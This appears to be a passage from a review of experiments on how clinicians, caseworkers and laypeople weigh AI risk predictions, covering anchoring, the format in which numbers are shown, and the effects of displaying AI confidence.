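To count overturned judgments, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA sequencing requires at least that share. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, the expert's estimate moved across the 25% line to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Those 38 give the published rate of 7% for automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking. By this count, the experts lost more correct answers than they gained by following the AI, even though their estimates improved on average. This can happen because the count includes a small change from 24% to 26% but not a large one from 80% to 60%.

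The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among the cases where the AI could have overturned a correct judgment. But nobody estimated the images twice without AI. An expert who says 24% one day may say 26% two weeks later whatever the AI predicts, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals.

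There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure didn't make them more common. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but the cases were so few and varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also used a regression to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. Overall, the weight was 0.55 on the expert's estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. The direction-free measure also rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. Experts with more experience moved their estimates less, as did those who were more confident in their first estimates.

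Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.44 weight as a moderate anchoring effect. But a weight near one half isn't by itself proof of bias, because one half is the best weight when the expert and the AI are equally accurate. Some of these experts were more accurate than the AI and others less, so the best weight was probably above one half for some and below it for others. The researchers themselves note that moving about halfway toward independent advice is generally rational.

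The regression could also give the AI a positive weight even if the experts had ignored it. Suppose the true figure is 60, an expert first says 40, and the AI's estimate is 60. If she looks again two weeks later and makes a better estimate while ignoring the AI's number, her answer moves toward 60, and that change adds to the AI's weight in the regression. Without a group that made both estimates unaided, we can't tell how much of the 0.44 comes from experts improving on their own.

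The same problem affects the comparison between good and bad predictions. Experts gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference suggests that they treated the predictions as advice and judged them fairly well, since an anchor should pull just as hard when it is wrong. However, a careful second look would also bring experts closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI whenever the AI was right. Rosbach and colleagues emphasize that 0.30 is well above zero and conclude that the experts couldn't fully disregard bad predictions. But an expert who can't tell that a prediction is bad has good reason to give it some weight.

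### Radiologists combining probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that a patient had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some read the same X-rays several times, with and without AI, in different orders, which provided the unaided repeat readings that the pathology experiment lacked. Many of the chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

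The AI matched the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did, and a statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's did better still. But the radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's probability. The average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they didn't ignore it. Clinical history, which the AI wasn't given, did make them more accurate.

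The radiologists' average performance stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the AI's probability helped them when it strongly suggested that a condition was absent, and hurt them when it was in the middle of the range. It helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident that the patient didn't have the condition. An ideal reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence badly.

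To see how, the researchers worked with log-odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and when two pieces of evidence are independent, their effects on the logarithm of the odds simply add up. The model was

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

An ideal reasoner would give the AI's evidence (b) and their own evidence (d) a weight of 1 each. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. These weights apply to log-odds, so they can't be compared with the pathologists' 0.44, which applies to percentage points.

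The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's probability as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both were based on the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate in the right direction but not far enough still does better than one who doesn't adjust it at all.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. The AI has analyzed the same shadow. If it usually gives patients with a shadow like this about 60%, then 30% suggests that this patient's X-ray is less worrying than most of them, and the radiologist should lower her estimate. If she instead treated the AI's number as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would raise her estimate to 85%, because 30% is three times the average. With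 the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the AI has little influence on her, but she still raises her estimate to 67%.

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would usually do best to assign a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to assign many more cases to a radiologist working with the AI. Individual radiologists also differed widely from the average, and 48% of them did improve with AI.

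*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found that a log-odds model fit poorly in a different task. The researchers asked 377 Americans for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. An AI then said that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimates. They moved toward the AI's answer by an average of 7 percentage points, even though it included no number that could serve as an anchor.

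Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one. In a log-odds model, strong beliefs should change least. Evidence that triples the odds takes a person from 50% to 75%, but from 5% to only 14%. Two other rules, in which people move part of the way toward a belief that fits the verdict, predicted the answers better. The pattern was the same whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. Large moves away from strong beliefs would help explain why the AI hurt confident radiologists' performance, although radiologists who see a probability may follow a different rule from laypeople who see a verdict.

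This is compatible with the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which people who were more confident in their own answer switched to the AI's less often. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale cut the odds of switching by about 42%. Someone who goes from 5% to 30% has moved a long way but would still answer "under 21", so a study that recorded only the answers would find no change.

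### Seeing the number before or after answering

If people treated a prediction only as advice, it shouldn't matter whether they saw it before or after making their own estimate. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) tested this with online workers. One group of 1,156 estimated the chance that a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial, and another group of 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Some workers never saw the risk tool's prediction, some saw it from the start, and some gave an estimate first, then saw the prediction and could revise. The estimates were scored on a scale where perfect predictions get 1 and answering 50% every time gets 0.75.

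| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Saw the prediction at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answered first: initial answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answered first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Answering before seeing the prediction gave the best results in both settings, though only slightly better than seeing it at once. Avoiding the anchor is probably not the main reason. These participants' initial answers were already much better than those of people who had no tool, apparently because they had learned from the tool's predictions on earlier cases. Across the designs, people also scored higher the more often they matched the tool's number exactly. One design filled in the tool's prediction as the default answer, which should create a strong anchor, but scores didn't differ significantly from those of people who simply saw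 the number.

Green and Chen also checked whether the tool influenced people more when its predictions were better. In nine of ten comparisons, it didn't. This seems to be only weak evidence against the advice explanation, because they judged each prediction by how a single case turned out, which is partly luck.

More troublingly, the same tool influenced people differently depending on the defendant's race. When its prediction was higher than what people estimated without it, those who saw it immediately moved about 50% of the way toward it for Black defendants and 12% for white ones. Neither anchoring nor sensible advice-taking would produce this gap. Among people who gave their own estimate first, the gap was 7 percentage points instead of 38. Part of that difference may come from the measurement, because Green and Chen compared these people with their own initial answers and everyone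 else with the average of the no-tool group. But the racial gap was also smaller, 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.3, when measured by how far final answers were from the tool's prediction, which avoids this problem.

Experts may respond differently to whether they see the AI's results before or after making their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the X-ray, and eight gave a provisional reading first. The AI showed a confidence level for each finding and added a red flag if the level reached 60%.

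Those who saw the AI's output at once reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who read the X-ray first. Overall accuracy was about the same (91% and 90%), probably because the extra agreement helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, those who saw the output at once were right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, these differences are uncertain.

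The flags give better evidence that AI results sway radiologists more than the information in them justifies. When the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, just too low for a flag, radiologists who saw the results at once reported the finding 20% of the time. When it was between 60% and 65%, they reported it 48% of the time. The flag added no information beyond the confidence level, so the information can justify little of this increase. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the results, the rate rose less, from 25% to 40%. The effect was also weaker for findings that need immediate care, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully.

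The eight who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 readings, and only about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so they rejected a lot of good advice. This fits Gajos and Mamykina's suggestion that answering first, as in the "update" design of the 2021 meal experiment, makes people stick to their own judgment. Their own answer may become the new anchor. The online workers in Green and Chen did revise toward the tool, and benefited. They had less expertise to defend, and adjusting a percentage may be easier than retracting a diagnosis.

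### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have reached opposite conclusions about how people treat advice from software. In research on algorithm aversion, as Green and Chen summarize it, people discount the advice because they often prefer their own judgment or another person's, and they tolerate an algorithm's mistakes less than a human's. In research on algorithm appreciation, people take an algorithm's advice more readily than a human's. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in which the average weight of advice was about 0.45 for algorithms, compared with the 0.30 typical of research on advice. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk had an average weight of 0.54.

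The two findings can both be true because they are based on different standards. For the pathologist whose best weight is 0.69, a weight of 0.45 is too low, but it is still more than she would typically give a colleague. People may also favor an algorithm until they see it make a mistake.

Comparing averages from separate studies is risky because the tasks and advisers differ. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* compares a personal AI with a human expert in one experiment, where the average weight of advice was 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. This suggests that participants didn't prefer either adviser, but the experiment could have missed a modest preference, since the 95% confidence interval for the human expert's weight in the pooled regression ran from 0.37 to 0.71.

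Giving an AI's estimate little weight doesn't show that people dislike or distrust the AI. In the survey by Agarwal and colleagues, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Before they started, they read about its performance and saw fifty of its predictions next to the X-rays. They still gave its evidence too little weight and overlooked how much it overlapped with what they had seen for themselves.

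## How the form of a number changes what people read into it

The radiologists in the last section saw the AI's estimate as a percentage. Designers can present the same estimate in many other forms, and people react to the form as well as the estimate.

Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 children by predicted risk into 20 equal bands of 50. Over the next two years, 100 of the children enter foster care, including 15 of the 50 in the top band. A child in that band therefore has a risk of 30%. A screen could describe this child in any of these ways:

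| Form | What the caseworker sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | Which children, and over what period |
| Frequency | 15 of 50 children with this score entered care within two years | How common care is among all 1,000 |
| Relative risk | Three times the average risk | The average, which is 10% |
| Rank | 20 out of 20 | The risk itself |
| Band or color | "High risk", or a red box | The risk, and where the band starts |
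| Words | "Unlikely to enter care" | How unlikely |

All six are accurate, though few readers would guess that "20 out of 20" and "unlikely to enter care" describe the same child. Of the 50 children with that score, 35 stay out of care, even though the rank looks like near certainty. Lower scores account for 85 of the 100 children who do enter care.

### Percentages and frequencies

The best-known evidence that frequencies help people reason comes from medical testing. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which 48 physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive screening test had colon cancer. Half of them read that 0.3% of people have the disease, that the test detects 50% of cancers, and that it is wrongly positive in 3% of people without cancer. Only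 one of these 24 physicians came close to the right answer, about 5%. The other 24 got the same information as natural frequencies, and 16 of them found the answer.

Natural frequencies are counts that follow one group of people through each step. For example, of 10,000 people, 30 have colon cancer, and 15 of those test positive. About 300 of the other 9,970 also test positive, so about 15 of the 315 people with a positive test have cancer, or roughly 1 in 20. Someone given percentages has to multiply each rate by the size of its group, a step the counts already include.

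A risk tool usually does this calculation itself. A caseworker who sees "30%" has no numbers left to combine, so the physicians' results give little reason to think she would understand "15 of 50" any better. Hoffrage and colleagues warn that a lone "1 of 10" isn't a natural frequency, because the counts have meaning only in relation to the rest of the group. Frequencies do have a more modest advantage, because they usually name the group. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticizes the statement "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because readers can't tell whom the 10% refers to. But a percentage can name the group too, as in "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes".

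Stating a risk as a frequency can also make it seem larger. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), 409 forensic clinicians judged whether psychiatric patients would harm someone within six months of leaving the hospital. They considered a patient more dangerous when the likelihood was stated as a frequency than when it was stated as a comparable probability. *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues) reports that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in the hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". The proposed explanation is that people can picture twenty violent patients more easily than a 20% chance. Clinicians also gave lower probabilities when the answer scale let them make finer distinctions among small ones.

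*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in UK surveys of 5,520 people in total. A person's risk of dying seemed lower when given as a percentage than as a number out of 10,000, although the effects of format were generally small. *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format* (Misuraca, Faraci and Scaffidi Abbate, 2022) found the opposite among 114 Italian students, who rated a patient's risk higher when it was given as a percentage (3.26 out of 7) than as a frequency (2.66). This is weak evidence against the usual pattern, because the percentage version began "Of every 100 patients", which made it partly a frequency, and the reported test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.06, not below 0.05 as the paper states.

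None of these experiments used AI outputs. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared the formats using a working AI model. Fifty people without training in skin cancer diagnosis judged whether 15 images of skin lesions showed cancer, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. One group saw no confidence level. Each of the other groups saw one format: a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a frequency derived from the calibrated percentage. Only the group that saw the frequency switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident. But when the AI was wrong and people in that group had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 in the group that saw no confidence level. The difference was not statistically significant.

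The frequency display changed the numbers as well as the format. When the AI was 72% confident that a lesion was benign, people read that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would be. The 51 is roughly 72% of 72, but a calibrated confidence of 72% should mean that about 72 of 100 similar lesions are benign. Multiplying the confidence by itself also exaggerates differences. Confidence levels of 70% and 90% become about 49 and 81 out of 100, so a 20-point gap grows to 32. People may have responded to these wider gaps rather than to the use of counts.

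### Absolute and relative risk

"Three times the average risk" means 30% if the average is 10%, but only 0.3% if the average is 0.1%. Similarly, a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1% halves the risk in relative terms, but the absolute reduction is one percentage point, so 100 people have to take the drug for one of them to benefit.

Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, systematically reviewed research on how people respond to different ways of presenting health risks. They concluded that people may perceive a risk reduction as larger when it is given in relative rather than absolute terms, and that the relative form is more likely to persuade them. They rated the evidence as moderate in quality, and none of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards. Some doctors are aware of the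 effect. One general practitioner interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients* said that a "50% risk reduction" can impress a patient, but that its importance depends on the baseline risk.

### Exact figures, ranges and pictures

Software can print more digits than the data support. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), participants saw a patient's predicted risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer as "1.11%". Researchers would need outcomes for about a million similar patients to measure a rate of that size to within 0.02 percentage points. The final digit is therefore hard to justify, and a patient would probably make the same decision at 1.1% or 1%.

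*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an experiment on exact and round figures. Its 2,000 participants chose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. One of these qualities appeared as a number and the other as a bar graph. Some participants saw easy numbers (75/100 and 25/100), and others saw awkward ones with the same values (51/68 and 23/92).

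With easy numbers, 84.1% of people chose the plan with more benefit when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With awkward numbers, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so giving a measure as a number no longer drew more people to the plan that did better on it. The awkward number 51/68 is exactly 75%, so the experiment tested how easy a number is to use, not how precise it is. It doesn't show whether people trust "1.11%" more than "about 1%".

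A range can show how uncertain an estimate is. In the invented example, the 30% comes from only 50 children, so the long-run rate for children with this score could plausibly be from 19% to 44%.

People may still give a range a lot of weight. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues asked people to choose between restaurants, with an estimated price shown as either $35 or $25 to $45. In both cases, participants favored the option that did better on the attribute given in numbers. The experiment used no AI outputs, and it measured which option people chose, not how well they understood the uncertainty.

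A picture can show which values within a range are more likely. In a quantile dotplot, each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. If a dotplot of a patient's predicted hospital stay has 20 dots, each worth 5%, and three lie beyond day eight, the patient has a 15% chance of staying longer than that. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) cites a 2018 experiment in which dotplots and cumulative probability curves improved people's decisions about public transport. Designers can show a 30% chance of a yes-or-no outcome by drawing 100 small figures and coloring in 30. Freeman and colleagues point out that this works poorly for very small risks, because a chance of 1 in 10,000 would need thousands of figures.

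### Ranks, bands and colors

Moving up one band on a ranked scale can add much more risk at some points than at others. Suppose that bands 17, 18, 19 and 20 each contain 50 children, of whom 8, 9, 11 and 15 enter care. The risks are then 16%, 18%, 22% and 30%, so moving from band 19 to 20 adds four times as much risk as moving from 17 to 18.

If the agency labels bands 18 to 20 "high risk", the label covers 150 children, of whom 35, or 23%, enter care. A child with an 18% risk gets the same label as one with a 30% risk, but a different label from one with a 16% risk. Coloring the band red restores none of the lost information and may sway people further, as the red flags did in the veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues.

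A band also depends on someone's decision about how much risk counts as high. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a 9-year-old and a 90-year-old who face the same additional risk of death, which means something very different to each because their initial risks were so different. Similarly, a 30% chance of foster care might justify a social worker's visit but be nowhere near enough to justify removing a child from home. With the percentage, an agency could use a different threshold for each decision, but a single "high risk" label applies one threshold to both.

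Bands do take less effort to interpret. They may be enough when every case in a band should get the same response, but they are less suitable when the reader has to weigh the risk against other considerations.

### Words and numbers

Doctors often describe risks without numbers. Neuner-Jehle, Senn and colleagues (2011) recorded 70 consultations for *How do family physicians communicate about cardiovascular risk?* and found that doctors used only words in 73% of them. Language models also tend to describe their uncertainty in words such as "likely" and "possible".

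People disagree about what words like "likely" and "possible" mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarizes the classic research, including Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Different populations gave similar average values for most expressions, but individuals varied widely. They varied most on "possible", which some people put near zero and others near 50%, so the average of about 37% describes few of them. In another collection of human ratings, from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), "likely" averages about 66%. A designer who replaces "70%" with "likely" would therefore convey roughly the right probability on average, but many readers would take it to mean something quite different.

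People also don't read opposite words as exact opposites. In the human data that Petridis and colleagues use, the average probabilities assigned to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. On those averages, "removal is unlikely" suggests a risk of removal 15 percentage points lower than "the child is likely to stay at home" does.

Petridis and colleagues then asked 19 language models to put a number on 11 expressions, ten times each. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher values, averaging about 51% for "possible". If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient will therefore tend to infer a lower risk than the model would assign to that word.

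The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points on average, a larger error than if they had answered 50 every time.

Asking a model to define a word doesn't show how it uses the word. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o, one of the 19 models, answer science questions and express its uncertainty in words. They then calculated which numerical values for those words best predicted whether its answers were right.

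| Expression | Average human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The fitted values shouldn't be read as success rates. The lowest is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and the others fall on evenly spaced steps between them, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them. "Likely" has the value 0, but GPT-4o probably wasn't wrong every time it used the word. The order is still informative. "I think" got 0.71, twice the value of "very likely", although people take "very likely" to express much more confidence. A reader who knows what people mean by "very likely" could therefore misjudge how much to believe GPT-4o when it uses the phrase.

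### When only one consideration has a number

Putting a number on one consideration can change how heavily people weigh it against others. Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing and a 70% chance of staying at the company. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw words in place of some or all of the numbers, with a key that gave the exact value of each term, such as "Almost certain = 95%".

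When the chance of advancing and the chance of staying were both given as numbers, 27.9% of people chose the engineer who was more likely to advance. When both were given as words, 32.7% did, which was not a significant difference. The share was 44.2% when only the chance of advancing was a number, and 21.8% when only the chance of staying was. The key gave everyone the same information, so mixing numbers and words must have changed the decision.

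People favor the option that does better on whichever attribute is shown as a number, which Chang and colleagues call quantification fixation. They found it in 20 experiments, some with real money. In one, participants hired a worker for a trivia game and earned more if the worker did well. Applicants' math scores predicted trivia performance better than their scores in a game about angles. Participants earned 6% less when the angles score was shown as a number and the math score as a bar graph than when the formats were swapped.

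The researchers think people favor numbers because numbers are easier to compare. The gap between 80 and 95 is clearly 15, but the gap between "very good chance" and "almost certain" is harder to judge. The park experiment supports this explanation, because the preference for the numerical attribute disappeared when awkward fractions made comparison harder. In a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans, people who felt more comfortable with numbers showed more quantification fixation, but skill with numbers made no significant difference. Being good at math may therefore not protect a professional from this effect.

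None of these experiments used AI outputs or tested professionals on their own cases, but many risk tools present a similar mix of numbers and words. A child protection screen may give a score for the chance that a child will be removed from home, while the allegation, the grandmother who could help and the harm that removal might do appear only in written notes. *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*, an article from the business school Chicago Booth, gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer who may have a number for life expectancy but none for quality of life.

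Most of the experiments compared two options side by side, whereas caseworkers usually judge one family at a time. But Chang and colleagues also found the effect when people saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. If the effect carries over to risk scores, a score could come to determine a decision without anyone planning it, which would make the score what Buçinca and colleagues call an end prediction.

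In the promotion experiment, the words and numbers gave the same information, so giving the numbers extra weight was clearly a mistake. In a real case, a well-tested score may deserve more weight than a vague note about the family. A caseworker who relies heavily on the score could be showing quantification fixation or good judgment, and only the outcomes of many such cases could show which.

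## What a stated confidence level does

People sometimes follow an AI when it is wrong. Showing how confident it is in each answer could help them follow it when it is probably right and use their own judgment when it isn't. A confidence line had no detectable effect in the 2021 meal experiment, but it appeared only when the AI was uncertain. Other researchers have shown a confidence level with every answer, and some have deliberately made it misleading.

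### Following the more confident answer

A person is meant to form an answer, judge how likely it is to be right, and compare that with the AI's confidence. If the two answers differ, the person goes with the higher-confidence one. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the ideal. It is a good rule for a yes-or-no question if both answers are equally likely at the start and the two opinions are independent, because an ideal reasoner who adds up the log-odds would then always choose the answer held with more confidence.

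Suppose a doctor and an AI each check the same 100 X-rays for fractures, 50 of wrists and 50 of ribs. The doctor reads 90% of the wrist X-rays and 60% of the rib X-rays correctly. The AI gets 60% of the wrists and 90% of the ribs right, so each is correct on 75 X-rays when working alone. The table shows what happens if the doctor always goes with the more confident answer.

| | Answer used for wrists | Answer used for ribs | Right out of 100 |
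|---|---|---|---|
| Both confidence levels match true accuracy | Doctor's | AI's | 90 |
| The AI reports 95% every time | AI's | AI's | 75 |
| The doctor feels 95% sure every time | Doctor's | Doctor's | 75 |
| Both are right about 90% of wrists and 60% of ribs | Tie | Tie | 75 |

If either the doctor or the AI is overconfident, the whole gain can disappear. In the last row, both confidence levels are accurate, but the doctor and the AI do badly on the same cases, so neither can make up for the other. The rule therefore works only if the AI is calibrated, the person knows their own accuracy, and the two make errors on different cases.

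Some miscalibration does no harm. If the AI reports 69% for wrists and 99% for ribs, it is overconfident by nine points on both, but the doctor still uses the better answer each time. Miscalibration does harm when it changes whether the AI's number or the doctor's is higher.

### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 participants predicted whether someone's income was above a certain level with help from an AI. They followed the AI more when its confidence was higher, so their trust was better calibrated from case to case, but seeing the confidence levels didn't make their final answers more accurate.

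The likely reason is that people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. People could see from a low confidence level when to be careful, but they could do little to improve on the AI's answers in those cases. They could do more with the beer reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, which helps explain why people and the AI did better together there than either did alone.

### Misleading confidence levels

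People find miscalibration hard to notice unless they learn which answers were right. They tend to believe the stated confidence, so they accept more wrong answers from an overconfident AI and reject more right ones from an underconfident one. When they do find out which were right, a few confidently wrong answers can damage their trust, which recovers slowly.

Warning people that an AI is overconfident helps them notice the overconfidence, but they then tend to distrust its answers as well as its confidence levels. They accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones, and their decisions don't improve overall. They would do better to lower their trust less. For example, if an AI reports 80% confidence on average and is right 70% of the time, someone who is right 65% of the time should still usually follow it.

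*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) found that showing confidence can help with one AI and hurt with another. In the experiment, 135 people sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as "bear" and "chair". Participants answered first, then saw the output of one of three image classifiers and could change their answer. About half saw only the classifier's top choice. The others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker green for higher confidence.

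The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, and lowered them by 23% with the worst, which was less accurate than people. It made no significant difference with a classifier about as accurate as people. The shading also made people switch answers less often with the best classifier and more often with the worst, the opposite of what a designer would want.

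The least accurate classifier also had the most miscalibrated confidence levels, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that these misled people. The experiment can't confirm this, because accuracy and calibration changed together. The shading also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so people may have been reacting to those choices as well as to the confidence levels.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. The researchers labeled each piece of advice as high, medium or low confidence. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), misleading on seven (the reverse) and medium on five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label was helpful and by only 2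 when it was misleading.

The helpful labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", were never wrong. An AI that is calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong one time in ten when it reports 90% confidence, so the 20-point gain probably overstates what ordinary calibrated confidence would achieve. The experiment also had no condition without labels, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them.

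People can respond strongly to a confidence label that is almost uninformative. Of the 15 puzzles labeled high or low confidence in one study, the label correctly signaled whether the AI was right on eight and was misleading on seven. Yet when the AI was right and people had started out wrong, they mostly took its advice if the label was high and mostly rejected it if the label was low.

### People's confidence in themselves

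In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the AI's confidence is calibrated but people's may not be. They asked 94 people to make 20 income predictions each, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Fifty participants also saw the AI's confidence, which averaged 60% on ten cases, where it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, where it got nine right.

People who saw the confidence levels accepted fewer of the AI's errors but made more mistakes when the AI was right. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw only the answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less overall because seeing the confidence levels reminded them that it could be wrong.

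A confidence level of 60% on a yes-or-no question means the answer is more likely right than wrong, even though the number looks like a warning. Overriding the answer improves accuracy only if the person's own answer has more than a 60% chance of being right. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, which used the same kind of task, people without AI averaged 64% accuracy. They were probably right less often on the hardest cases, so many people would have gained little by rejecting the AI's less confident answers.

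Ma and colleagues also found that people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly had more over-reliance and more under-reliance on the AI (correlations of 0.34 and 0.40). This doesn't show that poor self-knowledge caused the mistakes. The researchers counted every wrong final answer as either over-reliance or under-reliance, so people who were bad at the task scored badly on both. Such people may also tend to be overconfident, which could explain the correlations.

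Later experiments by Ma and colleagues give better evidence. Asking people why their answer might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, and so did giving them feedback on how their confidence compared with their results. Letting them bet on their answers didn't have a clear effect. When Ma and colleagues calibrated people's confidence and also gave them AI advice, people rejected good advice less often and made more accurate decisions, but they accepted just as many of the AI's errors.

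The AI can also change how confident people are in themselves. Li and colleagues had 270 people make 120 income predictions in three stages of 40. In the first and third stages, people worked alone. In the second, they gave their own answer and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%.

During the second stage, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's. In the third stage, without the AI, it was still closer than at the start. The shifts were modest, at 0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations. People's accuracy didn't change, so getting better at the task doesn't explain the change in their confidence. The shift was about the same whether the AI gave advice, had an equal say or made the decision itself.

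Immediate feedback on each answer weakened the AI's effect on people's confidence. With feedback, their confidence wasn't significantly closer to the AI's in the third stage than in the first. They could judge themselves by their own results instead of by comparison with the AI.

When a person's confidence drifts toward the AI's, choosing the more confident answer becomes a less reliable way to pick the right one. People in the experiment were right 64% of the time, so anyone whose confidence rose toward 80% would also have become more overconfident.

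The experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the drift the AI caused. Everyone saw the AI's confidence in the second stage, so there was no comparison group for how people's confidence would have changed with practice alone. The AI's average confidence was also the same for everyone. A stronger test would be to give some people a less confident AI and see whether their own confidence fell.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

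The classifiers in these experiments produced a probability for each possible answer. A language model writes free text, so a designer has to choose how to get a confidence level from it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) divides the main methods into three groups.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Suppose a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of these numbers and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 0.71, or an uncertainty of 29%. This measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the statement is true. The uncertainty can be high even when the statement is correct, for example because the model split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" when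 either word would be right.

A designer can instruct the model to give a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. This works even when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the model's stated number was sometimes a better guide than token probabilities, but treats such numbers as noisy measurements.

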